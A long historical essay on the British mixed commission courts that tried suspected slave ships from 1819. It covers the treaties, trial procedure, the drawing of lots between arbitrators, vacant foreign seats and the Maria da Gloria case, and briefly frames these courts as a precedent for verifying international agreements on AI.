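# The mixed commission courts against the slave trade, and what they offer as a precedent for verifying AI agreements

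## How Britain came to share courts with other slave-trading powers

The mixed commissions were standing courts that Britain set up by treaty, from 1819 onwards, to try ships seized on suspicion of slave trading. Britain shared each court with one partner: Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands or, later, Brazil. Each government appointed a judge, and as a rule nobody could appeal the court's judgments. The courts sat mainly at Freetown in the British colony of Sierra Leone, at Havana and at Rio de Janeiro, with a little-used one in Suriname, and they stopped work around 1870.

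If governments ever agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence, each will want to know whether the others are complying, and somebody will have to rule on the doubtful cases. Britain and its partners had the same problem with ships suspected of slave trading. British ministers tried other solutions before they turned to courts with a judge from each side.

### The ban of 1807 and the wartime seizures

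From 1 May 1807 an Act of Parliament forbade British subjects to take part in the slave trade or to bring slaves into British possessions. This was a large step, since British ships had carried 52 per cent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, according to earlier research cited in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez 2008). But Parliament could legislate only for British subjects and territory. Spain and Portugal still allowed the trade under their flags, and the United States, which passed its own ban in the same year, spent little on enforcing it at sea. Without further action, the trade would move to other countries' ships. The British planters of the West Indies, who had fought the Act harder than anyone, now wanted the foreign trade stopped too, because rival colonies could still import enslaved labour after their own supply had been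 cut off.

Britain was at war with Napoleonic France. Under the law of nations, as people then called international law, a state at war could stop merchant ships on the high seas, including neutral ones, to check whether they belonged to the enemy, carried contraband or were running a blockade. The captor took a suspect ship to a court. If the judge found the seizure lawful, he pronounced condemnation, and the owner lost the ship. If not, he ordered restoration, which returned the ship to its owner, sometimes with damages. In the colonies, these cases were heard by vice-admiralty courts, which were British maritime courts with no foreign judges. Naval officers began bringing them foreign slave ships along with the ordinary prizes of war.

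The leading case concerned the *Amedie*, an American ship that was carrying 105 captives from Africa to Cuba when a British warship captured it in 1808. The vice-admiralty court at Tortola condemned the ship, and in 1810 the appeal judges in London agreed. They admitted that Britain could not make laws for other countries, but held that, since Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, a British court could presume it unlawful unless the owner proved that his own country's law allowed it.

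At Freetown the chief judge, Robert Thorpe, went further and treated slave ships of every nation except Portugal as fair prize, because only Portugal had a treaty with Britain that recognised some right to trade in slaves. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman, 2006) reconstructs this reasoning from his letters to London. When Thorpe asked for instructions, Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, replied only that he must obey Acts of Parliament and respect treaties, and that the appeal court would correct his mistakes. On appeal, Scott reversed the condemnation of a Swedish slaver, the *Diana*, and rejected the Sierra Leone court's assertion that no civilised nation still authorised the trade, according to a case extract in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*.

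Britain's vice-admiralty courts had a real effect on the slave trade. Martinez counts 27 slave ships brought before them from voyages that began in 1810, or 17 per cent of the known total, and 22 from voyages that began in 1814, or 20 per cent.

Foreign shipowners still had reasons to distrust them. The judge and the captor were both British, and the captor stood to gain from condemnation. From 1808 the Crown paid prize money of £40 for each captive man, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. Helfman also describes a ring of Freetown merchants who seem to have kept bids low at auctions of condemned goods so they could resell them at a profit. In 1815, Spanish owners from Havana petitioned London, complaining of an "all-condemning Tribunal" whose governor had sent an armed expedition more than two hundred miles down the coast to seize ships, goods and captives.

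### Why the legal basis gave way in peacetime

All of this depended on the war. In peacetime, the law of nations gave warships no general power to stop foreign merchant ships, though they could stop pirates. A government that wanted this power over another country's ships had to obtain it by treaty. In the history of the mixed commissions, "the right of search" refers to this treaty right. Other governments were reluctant to grant it. Many suspected that Britain, now the dominant naval power, was using the slave trade as a pretext for controlling everyone's commerce.

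In July 1816 the British government conceded that its peacetime searches were illegal. The courts followed in *Le Louis*, a case about a French ship that left Martinique in January 1816. In March a British cutter, the *Queen Charlotte*, captured the ship after a fight off Cape Mesurado, on the West African coast. According to the pleadings in the High Court of Admiralty, the French crew killed eight of the cutter's men and wounded twelve. The captors argued that the ship had bargained for twelve slaves and that only the capture had kept them from being brought aboard. The vice-admiralty court at Sierra Leone condemned the ship.

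Scott reversed that sentence on 15 December 1817. He accepted that French law prohibited the trade. But he held that slave trading was not piracy under the general law of nations, and that although France had promised in an 1815 treaty to abolish the trade, it had not agreed to let British warships search its vessels. The search therefore had no legal basis, whatever the ship had been doing. In any agreement of this kind, a promise to stop an activity does not by itself give the other side a right to inspect.

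The project *Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies* credits the verdict with making British abolitionist policy more secure. The verdict did not start the treaty policy, though, because British diplomats had already signed treaties with Portugal and Spain by the time Scott ruled.

### From claims commissions to a standing court

Those diplomats were under pressure from the British public. In 1814 the Foreign Secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, brought back a peace treaty that let France resume slave trading for five years. More than three-quarters of a million people, in a country of about twelve million, signed petitions against it. Castlereagh privately thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations, but he now had to show results. On 8 February 1815, at the Congress of Vienna, the European powers issued a declaration that condemned the trade but set no date for ending it and provided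 no means of enforcement.

From the start, it was difficult to settle who should judge captured ships. When Castlereagh sought a mutual right of search from France in August 1814, he suggested softening the proposal by letting the courts of a ship's own country decide whether to condemn it. France refused, even when Britain later offered money or a West Indian island. In April 1817 British officials in Sierra Leone, answering questions from Castlereagh, advised that foreigners would object less if either their own national courts or a specially appointed tribunal judged the captured ships.

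Diplomats had a model for such a tribunal. In the Jay Treaty of 1794, Britain and the United States had agreed to send claims left over from the American Revolutionary War to a commission with members from both countries. The November 1815 peace settlement with France included a similar scheme for claims from the Napoleonic Wars, and Castlereagh later said that the slave trade treaties arranged judges and arbitrators in a way that resembled the 1815 scheme.

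Claims commissions of this sort dealt with past disputes. The governments knew roughly which disputes they were handing over, and the commissioners' work ended once they had gone through them. The slave trade courts would instead hear cases about future captures, for as long as the treaty lasted. Martinez, who traces the courts back to these commissions, doubts whether Britain's partners fully understood how new this arrangement was.

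The convention with Portugal set up both kinds of body. Besides the two commissions for future captures, it created a third in London, under the same rules, to compensate the owners of Portuguese ships that British cruisers had taken since June 1814. The London commission sat from 1819 until it finished its work in 1824 (Bethell 1966, *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*).

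### The treaties of 1817 and 1818

The three treaties had the same main terms. Warships carrying special written instructions could stop the other country's merchant ships on reasonable suspicion of illegal slave trading. They could detain a ship only if they found captives on board, a limit that slavers soon exploited and that later amendments loosened. A government whose warship made an arbitrary seizure had to pay compensation. If the court condemned a ship, the two governments sold it and shared the proceeds, and the captives received certificates of emancipation. Each government appointed a commissary judge and an arbitrator, who might have to break a tie.

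The treaties differed widely in what they banned, and the Portuguese one banned least. Portugal had already given up slave trading on the African coast north of the equator in a treaty of 22 January 1815. The convention of 28 July 1817, which the *Slave Trade Act 1824* reprints in full, added the right of search and the courts but kept the equator as the boundary. It also prohibited Portuguese ships from carrying slaves to any port outside the Portuguese dominions. The trade between Portugal's African territories south of the equator and Brazil remained lawful, and the convention included a model passport for ships engaged in it. The two governments left the date of total abolition to a later agreement. A separate article of September 1817 provided that the convention would stay in force for fifteen years after total abolition, unless both governments agreed to change its terms.

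Spain promised to go further. In its treaty with Britain of 23 September 1817 (text in the UK Parliament's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*), it agreed to end its slave trade north of the equator as soon as the two governments exchanged ratifications, and everywhere from 30 May 1820. Ships already at sea had six months to finish their voyages under the first ban and five under the second. Until 1820, a Spanish slave ship with a royal passport could take on captives south of the equator, at a rate of five for every two tons of the ship.

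The Dutch had promised complete abolition in 1814, and the treaty of 4 May 1818 bound them to back it with a criminal law within eight months of ratification. They were more cautious about searches, and the treaty, reproduced on pdavis.nl as *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, barred British cruisers from stopping Dutch ships in the Mediterranean or in European waters. It also limited each navy to twelve ships on this duty unless the other side agreed to more, and required each government to tell the other those ships' names, armed strength and commanders. All the treaties were reciprocal, so the British had to accept the same limits. A Spanish or Dutch warship could in principle stop a British merchantman, but the Royal Navy made nearly all the captures.

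Britain paid two of its three partners, Spain and Portugal, while the Dutch treaty contains no payment. Spain received £400,000, due in London on 20 February 1818, as full compensation for ships that Britain had captured earlier and for the losses that abolition would bring. In agreements of January 1815, Britain had promised Portugal £300,000 for ships seized up to June 1814 and cancelled whatever Portugal still owed on a loan of £600,000. Britain had apparently never paid the £300,000, so the 1817 convention set two instalments of £150,000, with interest at 5 per cent.

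Money only partly explains why Spain and Portugal signed. Martinez finds their motives partly obscure and points out that the sums were far less than real abolition would cost them. Helfman gives much of the credit to Thorpe's court and the naval captures, which she thinks forced the slaving powers to negotiate. The treaties give her view some support. The Spanish payment settled old claims over captured ships, and the preambles of both treaties list protecting lawful slave traders from British cruisers as one of their purposes. But by 1817 Britain had admitted that it could not lawfully go on searching foreign ships in peacetime, so the threat was weaker than during the war. The treaties look more like a settlement in which Spain and Portugal took compensation for the past and a say in future judgments, and Britain got the right of search it could no longer claim on its own authority.

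Brazil joined the system by taking on Portugal's treaties with Britain. It had been part of the Portuguese monarchy in 1817, and in 1823, after breaking away, its government agreed to abide by those treaties. In a convention of 23 November 1826, Britain and Brazil formally adopted the treaties of 1815 and 1817 word for word and agreed that all Brazilian slave trading would become illegal and count as piracy in 1830, three years after the exchange of ratifications. Under the British statute that put the convention into effect, *An Act to carry into Execution a Convention* (1827), only the mixed commissions could hear disputes over captures made under the convention, and no one could take such a dispute to the High Court of Admiralty or any other British court.

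### Two courts for each treaty

Every treaty provided for two courts, one on British territory and one on the partner's. Britain put all of its courts at Freetown. Portugal's sat at Rio de Janeiro, Spain's at Havana and the Netherlands' in Suriname. A captor could choose the nearer of the two courts or the one he thought he could reach sooner. After Brazilian independence the Rio court became Anglo-Brazilian and Portugal did not get a replacement, so Anglo-Portuguese cases could go only to Freetown.

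Legally, Freetown had three separate courts, and later four, each applying its own treaty. According to Bethell's notes on their expenses, Britain paid a third of the running costs there and its four treaty partners paid a sixth each, while at Havana, Rio and Suriname Britain and the host country split the costs equally.

Martinez compares the arrangement to a hub with spokes. Britain had an agreement with each partner, but the agreements gave the partners no rights over one another, so a Spanish cruiser could not use them to stop a Portuguese slaver. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, Russia proposed a single international institution with a directing council, courts and, in the boldest version, a naval force that could search ships of every flag. The British government doubted that anyone could run "so novel and so complicated a system" and kept to treaties with one state at a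 time. This let Britain start with the governments willing to sign, but the courts had no power over ships flying the flag of a state without such a treaty. France never joined, and the United States did not join until 1862.

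## The Freetown courts: how a captured ship was tried

The Freetown courts heard most of the cases. By the end of 1845 they had dealt with 528 ships, according to the annual return by two British officials there (Melville and Hook, 1845, *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845*). The courts at Havana and Rio each heard about fifty cases in their whole existence.

Geography explains much of the difference. The Royal Navy's patrol cruised mainly off West Africa, and a captor had little reason to take a ship across the Atlantic when there was a court on the same coast. *Slavery in Diplomacy*, by the British Foreign Office's historians, adds that the colony at Freetown had begun as a settlement for freed slaves, so it had officials who could receive captives, and that its vice-admiralty court had already been trying slave ships for years. The local authorities also mattered. Martinez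 notes that the colonial government at Freetown backed the courts, while courts in foreign ports got little help from officials and met open hostility from the public.

An ordinary case might begin when a British cruiser met a Portuguese ship north of the equator, carrying captives from the part of the coast where Portugal had banned the trade. The convention of 1817 (reproduced with its annexes on pdavis.nl) set out the required procedure, and Brazil later adopted the same rules.

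### From the search to the harbour

The cruiser had to carry a signed copy of the special instructions, in English and Portuguese. Its captain could not search a ship in a port of either country or within cannon shot of the shore batteries, except on stretches of the African coast north of the equator that had no local authorities. The boarding officer had to be at least a lieutenant and search "in the most mild Manner". He could not treat black sailors or servants as evidence of slave trading.

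The burden of proof depended on where the ship was caught. If a cruiser detained a slave ship north of the equator, the ship's side had to prove that the voyage was legal. If the cruiser had chased the ship from the north and caught it south of the equator, the captor had to prove that the voyage was illegal.

When the captor detained a ship, he wrote a declaration describing its condition and any changes since the capture. He recorded the latitude and longitude and counted the living captives. He also gave the slaver's captain a signed certificate listing the papers he had taken and the number of captives on board. These records let an owner prove that something had gone missing and let the court check the captor's account. A prize crew, usually a junior naval officer and a few sailors, then sailed the ship to Freetown with the slaver's captain and some of his crew on board.

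The captives stayed on board too. According to the instructions, this would make it easier to compensate the owner if the judges found the capture unlawful. The captor could land captives earlier for an urgent reason such as sickness, but he had to certify that it was necessary and take responsibility for it.

### The written case

At Freetown the prize officer gave the ship's papers to the registrar, the court's chief administrator, with an affidavit describing the capture. The cruiser's captain did not have to swear it himself, so his ship could stay at sea. The registrar then issued a monition, a summons to anyone with an interest in the ship to show why the court should not condemn it. *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure* (Brito 2023) traces these steps through the standard forms that London sent out in 1819. The British government's legal advisers had drafted the forms with the registrar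 of the London claims commission, under the supervision of Sir William Scott, the judge who had decided *Le Louis*. Although the partner governments had agreed to joint courts, the courts followed British Admiralty procedure.

The registrar put a fixed list of questions to witnesses from both ships. From the captured ship, he questioned the captain and usually the mate or the boatswain, who, according to the 1819 guidance, were most likely to know where the ship had been and what it was doing. He asked how each man had joined the crew, who owned the ship, where it had sailed, how the capture had happened and whether any papers were missing or destroyed. Two sets of papers giving different nationalities counted heavily against the ship. The registrar wrote his summary of the answers in English because the convention required each court to keep its records in the language of the country where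 it sat.

The two commissary judges then worked from the file. The convention had told them to take sworn statements themselves, but the courts copied Admiralty practice and left this to the registrar, so the judges were seldom present. This gave Britain an advantage at Freetown because the host government appointed the registrar, so both judges relied on summaries written by a British official. New Brazilian judges disputed the practice when they arrived around the start of 1842.

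Next, representatives called proctors argued the case for the captor and for the owner. Proctors did not have to be lawyers, and many of the judges were not lawyers either. The judges could call for more evidence or order an inspection of the ship. Nobody spoke for the captives, who were not parties to the case and seldom gave evidence. In 1826 six captives from a Brazilian ship, the *Activo*, did testify, and their evidence established that the slavers had bought all the captives on board north of the equator.

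Many trials were short. If the flag was clear and the captors had found captives on board, the judges had little to argue about. The harder cases depended on a ship's true nationality or, later, on whether its fittings showed that it was meant for the slave trade. The judges gave brief opinions, often citing earlier decisions of the mixed courts or of British vice-admiralty courts. The British government printed these opinions in its annual reports to Parliament.

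### What followed a judgment

The judgment was final. An owner who thought it plainly unjust could complain to his government, and the two governments could discuss removing the official responsible, but they had no procedure for reopening the case. Castlereagh presented this finality to Parliament in 1818 as an advantage over ordinary courts.

Condemned ships went to public auction, and some of the money paid for the courts. Britain gave much of its share to the captors as prize money, on top of any bounty they earned for the captives.

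The auctions were open to anyone, which was an obvious weakness. One Brazilian slaver, the *Henriquetta*, became HMS *Black Joke*, the most successful cruiser on the West African station around 1830, but slave traders bought other ships. Melville and Hook reported that two of the ships in their 1845 list had passed through the same harbour before as condemned slavers. Spain agreed in 1835 that condemned ships should be broken up and sold in pieces, but Portugal and Brazil had rejected the idea, according to Bethell's notes to *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*.

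Officials gave the captives certificates of emancipation and entered their names, ages, languages and identifying marks in a register. The court then handed them over to the colonial government, which under the convention was to employ them as "Servants or free Labourers". According to Haslam (2016), *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, the colony offered them an apprenticeship in the West Indies, service as a soldier, or a quarter of an acre to farm. Slave traders recaptured some of them despite their certificates. The register was also incomplete. The commissioner's return for 1841, Melville (1841), *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841*, lists 59,837 people emancipated at Freetown since 1819, but only 52,177 registered.

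The slavers' crews usually went free, because the courts tried ships and had no power to punish anyone. Sometimes officials sent a crew home for trial, as they did when they sent the men of the *Diligente* to Lisbon. In 1841 the Freetown commissioners proposed holding crews until their own countries could deal with them. Lord Palmerston, then Foreign Secretary, replied that there was no legal authority for it. The commissioners wrote back that crews were "invariably thrown loose on the coast" and helped to man more slave ships. British lawyers later read the 1842 treaty with Portugal as allowing the courts to hold crews for their own governments.

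### Captives waiting in the harbour

The judges were supposed to decide within twenty days of a ship's arrival if they found it practicable. They could wait up to two months for absent witnesses or missing proof, and up to four more if a party asked for it and gave security for the cost. Martinez found that cases actually took from a few days to several months, and that Freetown was generally the quickest of the courts.

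Delay endangered the captives, who had already survived the voyage and normally stayed on the ship until the judgment. Between two and thirty-one captives died on each of the ten ships that came before the British-Portuguese court at Freetown in the second half of 1838. The Foreign Office had told the commissioners in 1821 to ask the governor for help whenever a delay in landing captives might be fatal, and governors often agreed.

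Captors had a reason to object to landing the captives. A captor who lost his case had to return them or be liable for their value, so he was safer if they stayed on board.

Two cases from 1826, which Haslam reconstructs from Foreign Office files, show how badly these trials could go. The British-Portuguese court tried two Brazilian ships, the *Activo* and the *Perpetuo Defensor*, because Brazil was then still following Portugal's treaties. Both ships had illegally taken on captives north of the equator, but British warships had captured them south of it, where the convention did not allow them to be detained.

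The *Perpetuo Defensor* reached Freetown on 23 May. Officials put it in quarantine until the end of June, moved about 240 of the healthier captives to a government ship and left the sick where they were. In mid-June the British captain learned that the court could not accept his grounds for the capture, and offered to return the ship and the captives. The slaver's captain refused because he also wanted damages. In early July the acting governor put the captives from the government ship ashore without asking the court. The 88 still on the slaver then rose against its crew, and the captain, afraid for his life, let them go ashore. The judges ordered restoration on 28 September, 128 days after the ship had arrived.

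The 163 captives on the *Activo* were short of provisions and feared that the court would not free them. In late April they fought their way ashore. The captor asked for them back, but the acting governor refused. On 1 July the judges ordered the ship and the captives returned to the ship's owner, with damages.

In both cases the captives stayed in the colony and lived as free people, though the court had not emancipated them. The government's lawyers in London thought the people from the *Activo* should have gone back to the ship. They owed their freedom to their own escape and to a governor who would not return them.

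### The draw between the arbitrators

If the two commissary judges disagreed about the capture, the damages or anything else under the treaty, they drew lots to choose one of the two arbitrators. The chosen arbitrator read the file and discussed the case with both judges, and the three then decided by majority. This prevented deadlock without giving either government a permanent casting vote.

Martinez reports that the British-Brazilian court at Freetown decided 109 cases, but that a Brazilian judge took part in only 28. The two judges agreed in 18 of those and split in 10. In every split, the British judge voted to condemn the ship and the Brazilian judge voted to release it. Each time, the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw for arbitrator decided the case.

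It is easy to work out what such a system does on average. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the judges disagree. Suppose that the British judge is always the one who wants condemnation, that the judges condemn the ship whenever they agree, and that each arbitrator always backs his countryman. Then all of the agreed cases end in condemnation, and so do half of the disputed ones:

chance of condemnation = (1 − *d*) + ½*d* = 1 − ½*d*

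The judges disagreed in 10 of the 28 cases, so *d* was about 36 per cent. The formula then gives about an 82 per cent chance of condemnation, or 23 of the 28 ships. That total is made up of the 18 ships on which the judges agreed and, on average, five of the other ten. Depending on the draws, it could have been anything from 18 to 28. The real average may have been somewhat lower, because Martinez's figures show only that the judges agreed in 18 cases, and the judges may have agreed to release some of those ships.

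Under these assumptions, even a judge who opposed every condemnation could not lower the rate below one half. The draw limited how much a reluctant government could obstruct the court through its judge, as long as the other side had an arbitrator in place.

The odds in disputed cases are even as long as the two arbitrators are equally loyal to their own countries' judges, whether or not that loyalty is complete. If each arbitrator backed his own country's judge four times out of five, the chance of condemnation in a disputed case would be ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2, or one half. If the British arbitrator always backed his judge and the Brazilian did so only four times out of five, the chance would rise to 60 per cent. A government that appointed a more open-minded arbitrator than its partner did would therefore tend to lose more than half of the disputed cases.

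Some arbitrators voted against their own side. At Rio in the early 1840s, in the case of the *Dous Amigos*, the British arbitrator, Frederick Grigg, agreed with the Brazilian judge. Grigg had earlier refused to discuss the case with his British colleague, saying he might have to arbitrate it. The British judge thought the result strange enough to need explaining to London. The Foreign Office replied that an arbitrator could properly confer with the British judge "in a friendly manner" and give him advice. Brito, who describes the case, also quotes the British abolitionist David Turnbull's complaint that condemnation depended less on law or fact than on "the less fallible doctrine of chances".

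Turnbull was right about the ten disputed cases at Freetown. Two governments with many cases between them could accept such a system because each could expect to win about half of the disputes. An owner with one ship could not offset a loss with wins in other cases, and the draw could decide whether the captives were freed or enslaved.

### Empty seats

British judges decided the other 81 cases, three-quarters of the total, without a Brazilian judge to disagree with them, so they had no need to draw lots. If a Brazilian judge had sat in those cases and disagreed as often as in the 28, there would have been about 29 more disputes. If each side had won half the draws, about 14 more ships would have been released. This estimate is rough, because Martinez traces the sharpest disagreements to ships seized without captives on board, and such cases were not spread evenly over the years. Still, it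 suggests that Britain gained more from the absence of a Brazilian judge than it was likely to gain from luck in the draw.

The rules for filling vacancies were unequal from the start. When a British commissioner at Freetown died, the governor, the chief magistrate or the colonial secretary took his place. In 1834 the lieutenant-governor died while standing in for a British judge on sick leave, and the colonial secretary became both acting governor and acting judge. But when a Portuguese commissioner at Freetown died, the remaining members carried on without a replacement for the time being. The convention's stated reason was that Portugal would have difficulty finding suitable people in a British colony.

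The drafters saw the danger and, in this one situation, let the owner appeal to the commission in Brazil. But the right lapsed if the seat was still empty after six months. In 1823 Britain and Portugal extended the rule on vacancies from deaths to almost any absence. British officials had already been sitting alone since 1819, when Castlereagh told them to begin even though Portugal had not yet appointed anyone.

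Disease caused many of the vacancies. Bethell lists four British commissioners who died between 1826 and 1865, two of them within a few months of each other. A Brazilian judge died in 1834, and Brazil took about six months to name a successor. Martinez and Bethell date Brazil's later absences differently, but both show its seat empty for most of 1837 to 1841.

In 1831 Brazil's foreign minister, Francisco Carneiro de Campos, told parliament that Freetown's unhealthy climate had kept Brazil from filling its seats on the court, and that a new appointee would restore the protection of a "balance of votes". In its report the next year, the ministry blamed Brazilian absences for condemnations, including some of ships against which the captors had shown no evidence. Brazil could have tried harder to fill the seats, but Britain gained from every delay and had helped to write the rules that let its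 judges continue alone.

As Castlereagh had told Parliament in 1818, Britain shared its courts because foreign states would not submit to purely British ones in peacetime. But the foreign judges' seats were empty, so Brazilian owners faced a British captor and a British judge anyway. Unlike owners in the wartime vice-admiralty courts, they could not appeal to London.

### How independent the judges were

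The judges and arbitrators swore to favour neither side, and the convention forbade them to take money from the parties. The British ones were also well paid and, according to Bethell, earned a pension after only six years. Historians disagree on the salaries. Bethell gives the first British judge at Freetown £3,000 a year and the governor £2,000, while Brito, following another historian, gives the judge £2,000 and the governor £3,000. The posts could also lead to promotion. William Smith, for example, became registrar in 1825, arbitrator in 1826 and judge in 1832.

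Both the salary and the promotion depended on the Foreign Office, which watched its judges closely. Castlereagh told them in 1819 never to lose sight of their judicial character. London sent them legal opinions and sometimes told them they had decided a case wrongly. In 1822 it criticised their decision on the Spanish schooner *Rosalia*, and in 1837 it ordered them to write in black ink. The foreign judges also took instructions from their own governments.

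British commissioners also gathered intelligence. They reported on the slave trade to London, which passed useful information to the navy, and they sometimes wrote directly to naval captains about suspicious ships. A judge could therefore try a ship that he had helped the navy find.

Partner governments also sent some doubtful people. Brazil removed its judge at Freetown after Britain complained that he was associating with slave traders. Martinez still concludes that many of the non-British judges worked honestly, though not always with much enthusiasm.

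The captors had the most direct financial interest. Between 1839 and 1843, prize money from one fast and successful ship brought its commander £2,628 and the flag officer £1,359, and the rest of the crew shared more than £2,000. But a captor who made an unlawful seizure was personally liable for damages, and his government had to pay if he did not. Under the convention's rates, the owner of a 200-ton ship could claim £10 for each day of delay and a shilling a day to feed each captive. For 300 captives and a 60-day delay, this came to £1,500, before any claim for damage to the ship or for captives who had died or fallen sick. These rules discouraged reckless captures, but they did so by treating the captives as the owner's property.

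The judges sometimes ruled against the navy, and by the end of 1841 they had restored 22 of the 447 ships tried at Freetown. The 95 per cent condemnation rate does not show whether the courts were fair. Captors risked paying damages, so they had good reason to bring only strong cases, but British judges also often sat alone. Individual decisions are better evidence. According to the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839*, the commissioners refused to try a group of ships that they were sure belonged to the Spanish slave trade, because the ships sailed under the flag of a country that had not granted Britain the right of search. In 1845 the British-Brazilian court dismissed two cases because its treaty had expired before the captures.

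In the *Activo* case, the judges made the British side pay for the owner's legal costs and the damage to the ship. They left the value of the captives for the two governments to settle, because they did not want to reward an illegal slaving voyage. The slaver's captain never received anything for the captives, though Britain eventually paid £157 8s more than the judges had awarded outright. The British government's lawyers could be fair-minded too. In 1831 the Brazilian judge José de Paiva refused to proceed with the *Ismenia* case unless the captor was present. When the British commissioners complained to London, the King's Advocate, one of the government's chief legal advisers, told them Paiva was within his rights.

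By the 1840s, slavers had come to dislike the mixed courts, and some threw away their papers so that their ships would go to a vice-admiralty court instead. Melville and Hook thought these slavers wanted secrecy, and that the chance of winning had little to do with it. The mixed courts questioned the crew in every case and the British government published the answers, while the vice-admiralty courts examined witnesses only if somebody contested the capture. A slaver who expected to lose his ship in either court could therefore still avoid having his owners and route published.

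## The Maria da Gloria: nationality, latitude and the limits of the treaties

A mixed court could condemn a ship only if it belonged to the country whose treaty the court applied and had been seized where that treaty allowed. The case against the *Maria da Gloria*, a slaver under the Portuguese flag, failed at Rio de Janeiro because of the ship's nationality and at Freetown because of where it had been seized. As a result, 240 of its captives crossed the Atlantic three times and ended up back in Brazil.

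### From Rio to Freetown and back

The ship took its captives aboard in Angola around 26 October 1833. HMS *Snake* captured it on 25 November, just outside Rio harbour, with more than 400 people on board. Most of them were children under twelve, according to Brito.

The British-Brazilian court at Rio had dealt with Portuguese ships before. In the *Africano Oriental* case of 1830, and in three later ones, it released the ship but freed the captives. It relied on a royal decree of 1818, issued when Portugal and Brazil were one kingdom, under which illegal slavers lost their captives. Herbert Jenner, the King's Advocate, approved. He thought the treaty with Brazil did not cover Portuguese ships, and that the court could hear these cases only because of the decree.

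By the end of 1833 the court could no longer safely rely on the decree. The Brazilian judge argued that a Brazilian law of 1831 had replaced it. That law freed captives arriving from abroad and made the traders pay for their return to Africa, but Brazil had not yet settled where to send them. The British judge also disliked the earlier decisions, calling them an "anomaly" because the court had let the ships go.

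That left the treaty itself, which bound Brazilian subjects. The ship's owner came from Portugal but lived in Brazil. Both judges concluded from the evidence that he was still Portuguese, so they had no disagreement to settle by lot. The court declined the case, and the British commissioners reported this to London on 26 December.

The captors then took the case to the British-Portuguese court at Freetown. Joseph Denman, the officer in charge of the prize crew, sailed the ship there in 46 days. Portugal's seats on the court were empty, so two British commissioners, William Smith and H. W. Macaulay, decided the case alone.

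Under the convention of 1817, a British warship could search a Portuguese ship on either side of the equator but could detain it only north of the line. Rio lies more than 1,500 miles south of it. The ship had broken the convention by sailing without a royal passport for slave trading, but this did not make the capture lawful. On 22 March 1834 the commissioners told Palmerston that the court had been "reluctantly compelled" to restore the ship.

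The captives had spent about two months on board in Freetown harbour, according to an extract from F. H. Rankin's *Visit to Sierra Leone* (catalogued as the Bodleian Libraries' *Account of the capture of the slaver 'Donna Maria da Gloria'*). On 9 April, 135 days after the capture, the ship left for Brazil with 240 of them, while another 64 who were too ill to travel stayed in the colony. Haslam's *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which draws on the court's papers, gives 78 deaths between the capture and Freetown and five more in the harbour. But only 304 of more than 400 people remained, so the total number of deaths was probably nearer 100, and Brito puts it above 100.

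Smith and Macaulay wrote to Palmerston again on the day the ship sailed, in a letter that Martinez quotes. "As men," they told him, "our feelings have been greatly distressed." They hoped the case would help Britain obtain a new treaty with Portugal that applied in all latitudes. Brazil eventually freed the people who had gone back, under its law of 1831. By then most of them were on plantations, where it was practically impossible to enforce their freedom.

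### Who bore the cost of an unlawful capture

The commissioners had precedents for what they did. In December 1822 HMS *Bann* had seized the Portuguese schooner *Sinceridade*, with 123 captives, about eight miles south of the equator. That voyage was illegal too, which made compensation a difficult question for the Freetown court. Paying the owner the value of the captives would reward illegal slaving, but paying him nothing would give captors less reason to respect the equator.

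The court restored the ship. At least half the captives were already ashore because they were so ill, and Edward Fitzgerald, the British arbitrator, got the parties to agree that the captives should not go back. The two governments would decide later whether the owner deserved any money for them. Fitzgerald wrote that the commissioners felt for the captives but could free them "only so far as the Treaties will admit".

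Britain then told Portugal that, under its reading of the convention, a slaver on an illegal voyage deserved no compensation for captives, but a court should not condemn a ship that the navy had captured outside the agreed area. Portugal did not object, and Britain treated its silence as agreement. This settled who would pay for a mistaken capture but gave the captives no right to stay.

The captives of the *Activo* and the *Perpetuo Defensor*, who got ashore at Freetown in 1826, had no such right either. Captain Bullen had tried to justify his capture of the *Perpetuo Defensor* by pointing to one captive, Cacow, who claimed to be a British subject, but the argument failed. Cacow died four days after reaching the harbour. On 4 July the colony's chief justice refused a second application for habeas corpus, which would have required the captors to justify holding the people still on the ship.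 The slaver's side complained that contact with liberated Africans in the colony had made the captives rebellious, so at least some of the captives probably understood what reaching land could mean.

Colonial officials argued that the captives were free under *Somerset's Case*, a 1772 judgment that many took to have ended slavery on English soil. The government's lawyers in London thought the principle did not extend to people whom a captor had brought to Freetown for trial under a treaty. George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, told the commissioners to place the captives under the colonial government's care, without declaring them free, if "unforeseen circumstances" prevented restoration.

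In 1828 the King's Advocate criticised the court for separating the captives from their value. He thought it should have asked whether an owner who had violated the treaty could claim restoration at all. If the governments had agreed that such an owner could not, the owner of the *Maria da Gloria* would have had no right to take its captives back. Britain proposed to Brazil a joint declaration that would have made such captures lawful, but Brazil kept pressing for compensation instead.

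Smith and Macaulay therefore had a settled rule about money but none that protected the captives. They were even stricter with the owner than the court had been in 1826, because they also made payment for his legal costs and the damage to the ship depend on the two governments' approval. But nobody had landed the captives, and the owner's side could sail away with them.

Haslam concludes that the treaties made a captive's freedom depend on whether the navy had followed the rules. She accepts that the Freetown court seldom sent captives back, since some slavers agreed to free them or did not claim them. In a later essay for the University of Kent, she answers the objection that the *Maria da Gloria* was exceptional by pointing out that the treaties were about lawful captures and property. The case supports her, because the judges applied the ordinary rule, and in earlier cases only illness,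 escape or a private agreement had kept captives from being sent back.

### Palmerston and the residence test

Palmerston asked Jenner for an opinion on 31 March 1834. Jenner replied on 29 September that the Freetown judges could not have decided otherwise, and that the judges at Rio had made the mistake. The ship had fitted out at Rio and was due to return to Brazil, where its owner lived. Jenner wrote that, under the law of nations, a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business, wherever he was born. Palmerston passed this rule to the British commissioners at Rio on 8 October.

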